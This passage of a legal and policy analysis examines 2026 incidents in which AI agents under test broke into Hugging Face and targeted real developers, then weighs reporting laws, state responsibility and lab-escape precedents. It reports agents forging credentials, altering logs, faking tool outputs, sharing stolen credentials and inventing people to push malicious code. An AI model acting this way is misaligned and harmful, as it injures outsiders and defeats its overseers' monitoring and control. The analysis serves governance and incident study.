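According to the technical report, OpenAI's monitoring caught suspicious behaviour inside the company on 19 July, but OpenAI connected it to Hugging Face only on 20 July, with Hugging Face's help. This confirms a Reuters report, cited in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), that OpenAI did not realise its models were responsible until after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI's statement of 21 July might suggest instead that the company found the attack before its victim did, because it said that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". Sources also disagree about the date of the first contact between the two companies, when OpenAI was asking as a worried customer. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists it under 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI, while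 the technical report says 17 July.

OpenAI learned who the victim was only on 20 July, but some of its staff had known since late May that agents were getting onto the internet without permission, and its responders had known since 5 July that agents had seized control of an internal service. The technical report says early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while OpenAI's shorter summary, published the same day, says they "should have". The difference would matter to a court assessing due diligence, because "should" comes close to admitting a lack of care.

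OpenAI might also have prevented the intrusion with automated monitors, which it was already using to read the reasoning of many models in training but did not use in these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Most of the evidence about the warnings comes from OpenAI. The company asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agreed scope also excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were adequate. A foreign government trying to prove carelessness would want the records from May, June and early July, which the outside investigators did not review.

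### What the days without attribution cost Hugging Face

Until it heard from OpenAI on 20 July, Hugging Face had to treat the attacker as an unknown criminal, although the attack came from a test that OpenAI could have switched off. Hugging Face could not tell whether someone had tricked a commercial model into attacking or was running an open one without safeguards. It began replacing many more secrets than those it knew had been taken, advised its users to replace their access tokens, and hired outside forensic specialists. It also reported the attack to law enforcement agencies, but could not identify the attacker or a motive.

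Hugging Face also had to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions from its own side of the attack. Anthropic's models largely refused to do this work because the logs were full of real attack commands, and an open Chinese model then did it in hours. OpenAI held the rest of the record, including the agents' reasoning and the messages in which they shared what they had stolen. It later contributed to Hugging Face's analysis and gave the company access to its programme for trusted cyber defenders, but Hugging Face could have used both several days sooner.

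The delay also left Hugging Face's stolen credentials in the agents' shared notes and in the outside account, where Hugging Face could not remove them, until OpenAI's staff found them. On 19 July a different OpenAI model, in a separate test, found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control inside OpenAI. A later agent could have reused Hugging Face's credentials in the same way if Hugging Face had not replaced them.

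Earlier attribution would have saved work and worry, but Hugging Face had already ended the intrusion without help. Only a warning before 11 July could have prevented it. OpenAI did not know then that its agents would attack Hugging Face, though it could perhaps have found out that they had already used the site. On 26 May, agents in another training run used exposed tokens belonging to Hugging Face users to create a repository there. OpenAI has found no link between that episode and the July attack. Still, if the team that noticed the forbidden internet access in May had traced where the agents went, Hugging Face might have had six weeks' notice that OpenAI's models were using its customers' credentials.

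### Other companies' tests

According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI had described another unreleased model that left its sandbox and posted to GitHub a day before its statement on Hugging Face. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta had both said that their models had hacked real systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies, and the British government's testers also had an incident. The disclosures came so close together that some companies may have found their cases only because OpenAI's announcement prompted them to look.

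### California's test, element by element

California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force at the time. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, whether or not they have released them, so an internal prototype of that size is covered. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), recognises four kinds:

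- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, meaning a single incident in which a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

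Nobody was hurt in July and the damage was far below a billion dollars, so only the last kind could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, conclude that it arguably did not. Writing before the technical report came out, they were unsure whether there had been deception, since the agents might have just used every available means of solving the task. They thought the condition about evaluations was arguably met, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking inside a sandbox, not an attack on a real company. They thought increased catastrophic risk was the hardest element to prove, because every improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk a little, and a break-in with limited losses is far from mass injury.

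Evidence published in August makes deception easier to prove. Agents had used a forged credential to gain control of the internal store. According to Greenblatt, agents also tried to alter logs and deliberately faked tool outputs in more than 7 percent of the transcripts. OpenAI could reply that the fakes were easy to notice and that the agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive people. But the statute refers to deceptive techniques without mentioning motive, and a forged credential is deceptive whether a person or a machine checks it.

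The best argument for the opposite reading on catastrophic risk rests on the word "demonstrates". The fourth category covers what an incident reveals about future danger, so it can apply even if nobody was harmed. The definition of catastrophic risk also lists two possible causes of disaster that match what happened in July: a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human supervision, and a model's evasion of its developer's control. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote of capabilities that "could allow for real loss of control", so it would be awkward for the company to tell a regulator that the incident demonstrated no material increase in risk.

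OpenAI could still argue that it had no duty to report. A model that evades control meets the definition only if there is also a material risk of mass casualties or enormous losses, and these agents were looking for test answers. They were also careful in some respects. Forlini quotes a Hugging Face employee who found that the agents had run every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. By the end of August the case for a duty to report was probably the stronger one, but on 20 July a company could have decided in good faith that it had no such duty.

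That is a serious weakness in a reporting law. As Arnold and Llerena point out, reports are supposed to give regulators the information they need to judge an incident, yet here the developer has to judge it before the duty to report arises. Outsiders cannot easily check the developer's judgement, because California exempts these reports from its public records law and its first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027. Some officials have therefore used other powers. In late August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

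### Shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act uses the same four categories, so the same doubts would arise, but its deadline is much shorter. New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after determining that one has occurred, or after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

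The reporting deadlines for the July attack would have depended heavily on which event they were counted from. Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its models to the attack, New York's deadline would have been 23 July and California's 4 August. But the fourth category does not require an outside victim. If the agents' seizure of an internal service with a forged credential was enough, New York's 72 hours would have run from 5 to 8 July, ending three days before the agents breached Hugging Face. California's 15 days would have ended on 20 July, a week after the intrusion was over.

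Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, defines a critical safety incident in the same way, according to Arnold and Llerena. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the law's definition of catastrophic risk virtually identical to those in the other two states. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect on the same day as New York's, but many of its substantive duties begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

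All three states also require developers to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Nothing known about the July attack would have triggered this rule. New York's law exempts accredited universities in the state that do academic research on AI models, so a permitted facility on one of their campuses might not have to report under that law even if its agents did exactly what OpenAI's did.

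### The European duty and its research exemption

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Hugging Face's compromised servers might count as serious harm to property, and exposing personal data might infringe fundamental rights, but neither is certain.

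OpenAI has signed a voluntary Code of Practice that sets fixed deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. If the July attack counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI had until 25 July to report it. OpenAI published a blog post before then, on 21 July, but that does not count as a report to the AI Office.

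The Act may not have covered the prototype, which played the largest part in the attack. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and OpenAI never intended to market the prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol was released that month, so the duty could apply to Sol's smaller part in the attack, in which one Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face server and others copied private data. The prototype might still be covered if it shared its large initial training run with a product already on sale, because the Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider builds on one such run as the same model. Either way, the Commission's power to fine such providers was not due to begin until 2 August 2026.

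Exempting unreleased research models would defeat the purpose of an agreement on permitted facilities, because those facilities would mostly hold models that nobody intends to sell.

### Stolen weights before anyone is hurt

If a thief copied the weights of a leading model, none of the three states would require a report unless death or bodily injury resulted. The developer would then have to connect that harm to the stolen copy, which would be as hard as tracing crimes to LLaMA. A report could come sooner if the model had removed its own weights by deceiving its developer, because the fourth category might then apply. California and New York require large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, which may help prevent a theft but would not alert anyone after a theft had happened.

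The European definition of a serious incident does not mention model weights either, but the Code's five-day reporting period covers serious breaches in which a person or the model itself removes them. Only signatories have committed to follow the Code, and Meta declined to sign in 2025.

| Law | In force in July 2026? | Ordinary deadline | Who receives the report | Weights stolen, nobody hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
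| California SB 53 | Yes | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | No report |
| New York RAISE Act | No, from January 2027 | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No report |
| Illinois SB 315 | No, from January 2027 | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and attorney general | No report |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code | Yes, but without fines until August | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Report within 5 days under the Code |

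Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report model theft and loss of control even when no harm has followed. For many incidents, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, they would accept slower reports so that companies can concentrate on containing the damage. A slower report suits a regulator that wants to learn from an incident, but it would not have helped Hugging Face, which needed to know within hours whose agents were on its servers. They also suggest a simple early notice followed by a full report, which would come closer to meeting both needs if the victim received the early notice too.

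### What Congress has proposed

When the attack happened, Congress had a bill before it that would require developers to report safety incidents involving their models. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had introduced the bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, in late June, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

Days after OpenAI's announcement, Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to report incidents and be able to shut down, slow or suspend their most powerful systems. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled* says the bill would apply to companies with at least $500 million a year in revenue from such technology. It would generally cover models developed with at least $100 million worth of computing power, and penalties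 could reach $20 million a day. Federal authorities could also order a model halted, but that power would have been of little use on 11 July, because neither OpenAI nor the government knew then that there was anything to halt.

A separate proposal from six House members of both parties would send the most powerful models to independent security auditors accredited by the Commerce Department, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Audits could have helped Hugging Face more than a kill switch, because an auditor who visited OpenAI in June might have asked why agents were leaving each other notes.

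On 6 August, Lieu was still urging Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI kill switch bill*, 2026). Any of these bills not passed by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### No duty between states

The reporting duties described here all require companies to report to regulators. California's officials may pass those reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. New York's office may share them with other governmental entities. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission and EU member states to exchange confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. None of these rules requires officials to warn a foreign government.

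Suppose the agents had broken into a hospital group in Brazil instead. The Brazilian government would have learned about the attack from the hospitals, and about OpenAI's role from OpenAI's blog. The United States would not have broken any promise by staying silent. For most of that time it would also have had little to pass on, because American authorities are not known to have had more than a victim's report of an unknown attacker until OpenAI identified its models on 20 July.

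An agreement requiring governments to warn one another within 24 hours would not have changed this if the 24 hours began when the government learned of the incident. If they began when the facility's staff learned that agents had taken control of an internal service, other countries would have been warned by 6 July, five days before the intrusion. That warning could not have named a target, and such warnings would often turn out to concern nothing serious. To send one, a government would need a law requiring the laboratory to report a sandbox escape immediately, before anyone knows whether it has done harm.

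## The UK government's own tests, July 2026: when the laboratory belongs to the state

Twelve days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, a government laboratory had a similar accident. From 25 to 28 July 2026, AI agents under test at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to trick strangers on the internet into accepting or running malicious code. AISI is part of the British government, so its staff's conduct counts as the United Kingdom's, but it is much harder to name a rule of international law that the UK broke.

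### What the agents did

AISI tests leading AI models to find out how dangerous they are. In July it was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. They gave the agents open internet access, as a human attacker would have, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

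In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, most of them part of one sustained effort by one agent. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19. The other two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face attack. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

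In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent messages and files to other people, and one left public notes offering its accounts to any agent working on the same challenge. Later agents found the notes and used the accounts. AISI found no resulting harm, though it conceded that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

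On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they stopped every run and isolated the machines. The agents' activity had gone undetected since 25 July because nobody had set up monitoring to watch the tests as they ran. AISI told GitHub, which helped it remove what the agents had left behind and inform the users they had approached. It also contacted other affected parties. Its account, published on 4 August, did not list any foreign government among those it had told.

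AISI stressed that no agent had escaped its sandbox, since staff had opened the internet connection on purpose. An agreement that required notice only of an "escape" would therefore not have covered the incident. The parties would have to define outside action by whom the model affected, whether or not it broke through a barrier.

### What investigators found afterwards

AISI also searched its older tests for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed, and had scanned about 40,000 transcripts when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring. METR, which had examined part of the Hugging Face incident,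 agreed to review this one too but had not published its findings by early December.

The most detailed later study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), came from inside AISI. During the incident, Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. The researchers tested whether better information would have stopped the model. They rebuilt the situation in a simulation with no internet access and edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With all 16, the model still continued the attack in all 25 trials, although it usually said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm a real person. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 trials.

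The problem extended beyond Mythos 5. In a further set of 100 simulated challenges, six of eight models sometimes tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders. Newer Anthropic models did better, but they also recognised more often that they were in an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models had improved or had only noticed the test.

These results mean that telling a model where to stop is a weak safeguard for a state running such tests. AISI (2026) drew the same conclusion in October, writing that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. A laboratory that relied on written instructions after October would find it harder to show reasonable care than AISI would for its July tests.

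### A laboratory inside a ministry

If a model leaks from a government laboratory, an injured state does not have to show that the host government supervised a company badly. AISI's web page for the study by Järviniemi and colleagues describes the institute as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and a ministry is a state organ under Article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles. Article 4 covers state organs whatever their functions, so it applies even though AISI does research and has no power to give orders.

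Everything AISI's staff did at work is therefore the UK's conduct, including small mistakes. In some runs, for example, they misconfigured the task so that it falsely appeared to the agent to require going outside the test. If a company's engineer had done that, the host government could have argued that no reasonable inspector would have caught it. The UK can't make that argument here, because the mistake was its own conduct.

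A ministry that runs a laboratory may also have no outside supervisor. The American reporting laws that applied to OpenAI, or soon would, bind developers, and AISI had not developed the models. If an agreement licensed private laboratories but let governments vouch for their own, the facilities for which states are most directly responsible would receive the least supervision.

### Whether a state acts through its software

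The agents, not AISI's staff, wrote to the maintainer and invented the false identities, and nobody had told them to. No international court has decided whether the acts of an autonomous agent are the acts of the state that runs it, and lawyers could answer in at least four ways.

One answer treats the agent as equipment. A navy that lays a mine is responsible for any ship the mine sinks, even though no sailor chose the ship. Mistakes about the target do not change this. When American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the United States explained that it had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav supply office, but nobody doubted that the bombing was an American act. On this view, what the agent did is a consequence of AISI starting it, and it doesn't matter that Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a persona. One objection is that a mine only does what its makers designed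 it to do, whereas AISI's agents came up with the deception by themselves. But AISI chose to run agents that look for routes their operators have not thought of, and they were worth testing for that reason.

A lawyer could also compare the agent to an official who exceeds their authority, whose acts still count as the state's. AISI's agents were working on the task AISI had set, so even acts that went beyond it would count as the UK's. This comparison gives a clear result, but it is hard to reconcile with the text of Article 4, which covers a person or entity that has the status of a state organ, usually under national law. British law gives software no such status.

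If the agent were more like a hired contractor, the UK might not be responsible, because the International Court of Justice has read Article 8's requirement of state control strictly. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), it held that American money, training and weapons for the contra rebels did not make the rebels' abuses American acts, because the United States had not directed the particular operations. AISI did not direct the approach to the maintainer either. But if this test applied to software, a state would be responsible for less as its agents became more independent. Rewarding governments for giving up control in this way is a strong reason to reject the comparison with a contractor.

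The last possibility is that only human conduct can be an act of the state. The International Law Commission wrote in its commentary that such an act "must involve some action or omission by a human being or group". The agents' messages would then be events, like a fire that spreads from government land, and the UK would be responsible for opening the internet connection, removing the filters and failing to watch.

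Treating the agent as equipment seems the best reading. It requires no new legal person, and it is close to the position governments took in UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2022. They accepted that what state organs do with such weapons is attributable to the state. The main alternative is that only human conduct counts, and the choice affects what an injured state has to prove. If the agent is equipment, a state whose agent intrudes has broken any rule that forbids intrusion outright, however careful its staff were. If only human conduct counts, the UK can reply that its staff never intruded on anyone, and the dispute becomes whether they took enough care. An agreement could avoid the argument by providing that a model's acts count as acts of whoever runs it.

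### Non-intervention and sovereignty

With no agreement on AI in force, any duty that the UK broke would have to come from customary law.

The UK and most other governments accept that the rule of non-intervention applies to computer networks. The rule forbids a state to coerce another state in matters that state is entitled to decide for itself. In a speech in May 2022, Suella Braverman, then the UK's Attorney General, said that disrupting hospital computers, a country's financial system or its elections could break the rule. Inventing people to pester a programmer about a code change falls far short of these examples. Even a successful attack might not have broken the rule, since it is hard to identify either a coercing state or a coerced one.

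Sovereignty is more promising for a claimant, because many governments, though not the UK, regard it as a separate rule that a state can break without coercing anyone. In May 2018 Jeremy Wright, then Attorney General, said he was not persuaded that international law contained a specific rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace, beyond the ban on intervention. The UK repeated this in a written statement in June 2021, arguing that the general concept of sovereignty was not a clear enough basis for a further prohibition. Braverman held the same position a year later.

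Supporters of the rule can cite the *Nicaragua* case, in which the International Court of Justice found that American flights over Nicaragua violated its sovereignty and treated this as a separate wrong from intervention. The UK's defenders can reply that an aircraft, unlike a message, is physically present in the country it crosses. States also spy on one another's networks all the time, and the victims seldom complain that this broke international law.

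The positions that governments have published differ on both sovereignty and due diligence:

| Government or body | Is violating sovereignty in cyberspace a separate breach? | Is due diligence binding in cyberspace? |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom (2018, 2021, 2022) | No | Not yet |
| United States (2021) | Sometimes, but remote operations are not unlawful in themselves | Not enough state practice to show it |
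| New Zealand (2020) | Yes, but its limits are unsettled | Not yet convinced |
| Germany (2021) | Yes, above a threshold of impact | Yes |
| Netherlands (2019) | Yes | Yes |
| France (2019) | Yes, including any effects that a state produces on French territory by digital means | Yes |
| African Union (2024) | Yes, for any unauthorised access, however slight | Yes |

So the strength of a claim would depend heavily on where the maintainer lives, which AISI has not published. France could argue that a British state body had produced effects on its territory by digital means. Germany would probably regard a refused code change as too slight. The United States, where GitHub has its headquarters, would struggle to call it a breach without abandoning its own view of remote operations. An African government could rely on the strictest rule in the table but would have to show that the agents gained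 access to a system without permission. Most of what AISI described was deceptive use of services that anyone can sign up for. GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service, but breaking a contract with a company is not a wrong against a state.

Denying that a rule of customary international law exists does not by itself exempt a state from it. But a state that persistently objects while a rule is forming may be exempt, and the UK has openly objected since 2018 to applying the sovereignty rule to computer networks. No international court has yet ruled on whether the rule applies to them, and a claimant would have to win that point before a court considered what AISI did.

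### Due diligence in cyberspace

The duty of due diligence usually concerns what other people do from a state's territory, so it may fit a claim about AISI's own conduct poorly, even though AISI's fault was mainly carelessness. The duty may also not be binding. A UN group of experts from 20 governments recommended in 2015 that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful acts with computers. The UK wrote in 2021 that because states had called this a non-binding norm, there was not yet enough practice to make it customary law. Israel had also doubted in 2020 that the duty was binding.

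Suppose the duty did bind the UK. If a state breaches it only by tolerating activities it knows about, the UK did well, because it stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. The Netherlands takes the stricter view that the duty also covers activities on networks a state controls that it should know about, even if it doesn't. Under that view, AISI's failure to watch its own agents from 25 July counts against the UK.

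Even the Dutch version applies only to activities that violate a right of another state, so a claimant who fails to show that the agents violated another state's sovereignty will probably fail on due diligence too. The environmental duty from the *Pulp Mills* case would not help either. All 19 actions could therefore be the UK's own conduct without any of them being a breach.

An agreement would easily have changed this. If the UK had promised that no model under test would act against outsiders, it would have broken that promise on 25 July. If it had promised to tell other parties within 24 hours of discovering such an act, the deadline would have been the morning of 29 July, and AISI's publication on 4 August would have been six days late. If it had promised to take all appropriate measures, someone would have had to judge how careful AISI had been.

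### The risk AISI did not reconsider

AISI supplied some of the evidence for that judgement. It wrote that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". An injured state would cite this admission first. The International Court of Justice gives particular weight to senior officials' statements acknowledging facts unfavourable to their own state. A research institute's blog post carries less weight, but AISI knew how the tests worked and had little reason to exaggerate its own failings.

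Still, the sentence reflects hindsight. Almost any laboratory will wish after an accident that it had acted sooner, but a court would ask what AISI could have known by 25 July. AISI wrote that it had not anticipated behaviour of this kind or severity, and that testers commonly gave agents internet access with the filters off. Common practice is a weak defence, for the reason the *Alabama* tribunal gave in 1872, but it does make the lapse look less like recklessness.

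Two other facts count against the UK more than the admission does. AISI already used fine-grained controls on network access in all its other evaluations, but left them out of the tests that most needed them. And on 21 July, four days before AISI's agents first targeted real people, OpenAI had announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test with their filters off. After that, any laboratory giving similar models an open internet connection had reason to pause, or at least to assign somebody to watch. Four days is a short time for a public body to change its procedures, but it is more than enough to stop a test. Under a duty of due diligence, the case against the UK would be fairly strong even if AISI had admitted nothing.

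Better standards now exist, but they came too late to apply to the July tests. In November 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence and cyber security agency, published *Securing AI testing environments*, which covers tests with reduced safeguards. It advises laboratories to limit what agents can reach and to rehearse emergency shutdowns, and it warns against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards. A court could use this guidance to judge an accident in 2027. AISI also added live monitoring in September, but this does not prove that leaving it out in July was careless.

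If governments expect frank reports to be used as evidence against them, their laboratories will write less frankly. The law has dealt with this problem in different ways. In England and Wales, under the Compensation Act 2006, an apology does not by itself amount to an admission of negligence. International rules on air accidents require investigators to look for causes, not assign blame. But in 2014, in *Rogers v Hoyle*, the English Court of Appeal allowed the family of a man killed in a biplane crash to use the official accident report in a claim against the pilot.

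A court could sensibly draw a similar line for AISI, accepting its account of what happened while forming its own view of whether that was careless. AISI's candour would then do the UK little harm, because the damaging facts would count against the UK however AISI worded them. However, air accident investigators have no part in the flights they investigate, whereas AISI and Anthropic have each examined an incident in which they had a part. Until METR publishes its review, a foreign government judging the UK's care would have to rely mostly on what AISI and Anthropic chose to disclose.

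## Escapes from licensed laboratories: SARS in Beijing, 2004, and foot-and-mouth at Pirbright, 2007

AISI's tests did not require a licence, so a foreign government could not check AISI's account against an inspector's file. Laboratories that handle dangerous germs usually have inspectors, but germs still escape from them. In 2004 the virus that causes SARS, a severe pneumonia, escaped from a state institute in Beijing. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus, which infects livestock, escaped from Pirbright, a site in southern England that a public institute shared with a private vaccine maker.

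### Eleven weeks in Beijing

The first SARS epidemic killed nearly 800 people before it came under control in July 2003, according to the Bulletin of the World Health Organization's *SARS outbreak over, but concerns for lab safety remain* (2004). The National Institute of Virology in Beijing, part of China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention, was among the laboratories that kept the virus for research. A 26-year-old medical student surnamed Song worked there from 7 to 22 March 2004 and then fell ill, according to CIDRAP's *New SARS cases in China may stem from lab* (2004). Her mother died of pneumonia on 19 April.

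Doctors did not recognise Song's illness as SARS until a nurse who had caught it from her was also in hospital. China's Ministry of Health reported the first case on 22 April, about four weeks after Song's symptoms began, and the institute's laboratory closed the next day. China had no treaty duty to report the outbreak, because the international health rules then in force covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever.

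By 29 April the ministry had reported nine cases and one death, that of Song's mother, according to the American CDC's *SARS Update* (2004). The nurse had infected relatives and other contacts. CIDRAP's *WHO says SARS outbreak is contained, but cause still unclear* reported that every infection traced back to Song except that of a 31-year-old man who worked at the institute. Health officials kept nearly 1,000 contacts under observation in Beijing and Anhui, Song's home province. The outbreak ended in May without reaching another country.

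Investigators from the World Health Organization (WHO) concluded that the institute was the most likely source and that at least four of its workers might have caught SARS there. Two of them had been ill in early February, eleven weeks before the first report, but nobody connected their illness to SARS until blood tests found antibodies, according to Infection Control Today's *Investigation into China's Recent SARS Outbreak Yields Important Lessons*. Some later lists give eleven cases for Beijing, probably because they add these two to the nine.

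### Virus that was supposed to be dead

The institute ran experiments with live SARS virus in February and March, but neither Song nor her colleague was known to have taken part, according to the WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2004). The suspected source was inactivated virus, which is treated to stop it from infecting people. The Chinese inquiry concluded that staff had used such material in an ordinary laboratory without properly checking that the treatment had worked.

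Other laboratories have made the same mistake. In 2015 the American military found that its laboratory at Dugway, Utah, had been sending live anthrax to other laboratories because its treatment had not killed all the spores.

The nearest equivalent in AI would be a hazardous research model that its makers have retrained to be harmless and then moved to an ordinary server. Hubinger and colleagues found that a planted behaviour could survive safety training, so the makers could easily be wrong to think the model harmless. An agreement could keep the retrained copy under the same rules as the original until someone outside the team has tested it.

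In July 2004 the ministry blamed negligence and disciplined five officials. Li Liming, the director of the Center for Disease Control and Prevention, resigned. In November the government issued national rules on laboratory biosafety, which China had lacked when Song fell ill.

The Beijing institute belonged to the state, so its carelessness was probably attributable to China under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility. But China had made no commitment to other countries to contain the virus, and nobody abroad had caught it, so the officials answered only to their own government.

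### The drains at Pirbright

Foot-and-mouth disease rarely harms people, but it spreads so fast among cattle, sheep and pigs that Britain slaughtered more than six million animals to end an epidemic in 2001. On 3 August 2007 vets confirmed the disease on a farm in Surrey, about three miles from the Pirbright site. Scientists soon identified the virus as O1 BFS, a laboratory strain that no longer circulated among farm animals.

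The strain, O1 BFS, pointed to where the virus came from, though less precisely than the watermark in Mistral's leaked model. Pirbright had three occupants: the government-run Institute for Animal Health, the vaccine maker Merial, and a small company called Stabilitech. All three were working on the strain, according to Raleigh (2007), in *Foot & Mouth outbreak linked to process failings*.

The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's regulator of workplace safety, took four days to report a "strong probability" that the virus had come from the site, as CIDRAP's *Lab leak likely caused UK foot-and-mouth outbreak* (2007) recounts. It published its final report on 7 September. By then its inspectors had worked out a likely route:

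1. Waste water containing live virus entered the drains, probably from Merial's buildings.
2. It leaked into the soil from old pipes that tree roots had pierced, and heavy rain in July helped bring it to the surface through badly sealed manholes.
3. Between 20 and 25 July contractors' lorries carried contaminated soil off the site and down a lane close to the first infected farm.

The inspectors could not be certain which laboratory was responsible. Merial had treated its waste before sending it to the institute for final treatment, and Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* says the inspectors accepted that the company had done what was required. But the first treatment did not reliably kill the virus, so the pipe between the two plants should have been as secure as the laboratories.

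The people in charge had known for years that the pipe was in poor condition. The World Socialist Web Site (2007), a partisan outlet, reported that Merial wrote to the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) in July 2004 about problems with the drains, citing a copy of the letter obtained by Channel 4 News. It also reported that Hilary Benn, the Defra minister, admitted that Merial and the institute had long disagreed about who should pay for repairs. Brian Spratt, the scientist who led a separate review for the government, called inspection and record-keeping at the plant "complacent", according to The Independent's *Government lab blamed for foot-and-mouth*.

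If Britain had promised other countries to take all appropriate measures to contain the virus, Merial's letter would have been the most damaging evidence against Britain. Defra had three years to order the repair or pay for it. A claimant would not have needed to prove whether the virus came from the institute or the company, because Defra's failure to act was the British state's own conduct either way.

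### Licensor, funder and customer

Defra licensed the laboratories at Pirbright to hold the virus and inspected them. It was also their customer. It paid the institute for research and for diagnosing suspected cases, and it relied on Merial for vaccine, ordering 300,000 doses in the first days of the outbreak. Much of the institute's remaining money also came from the government, through a public research council.

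A strict inspector could have closed the drains until somebody replaced them. But that would have interrupted the work of the country's main foot-and-mouth laboratory and of a vaccine supplier, and the government would probably have had to pay for at least part of the new pipe. The one body with the power to end the argument over the drains therefore had reasons to let it continue. This doesn't prove that the overlapping roles caused the neglect, since landlords and tenants with no link to government also argue about drains.

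After the 2007 foot-and-mouth outbreak, a review led by Bill Callaghan recommended moving inspections to the Health and Safety Executive, which took them over in 2008. The same conflict of interest could easily arise with AI, because a government that licenses a permitted facility may also fund its safety research and buy the company's models for its own ministries. An agreement could require the inspectors to come from a body that does neither.

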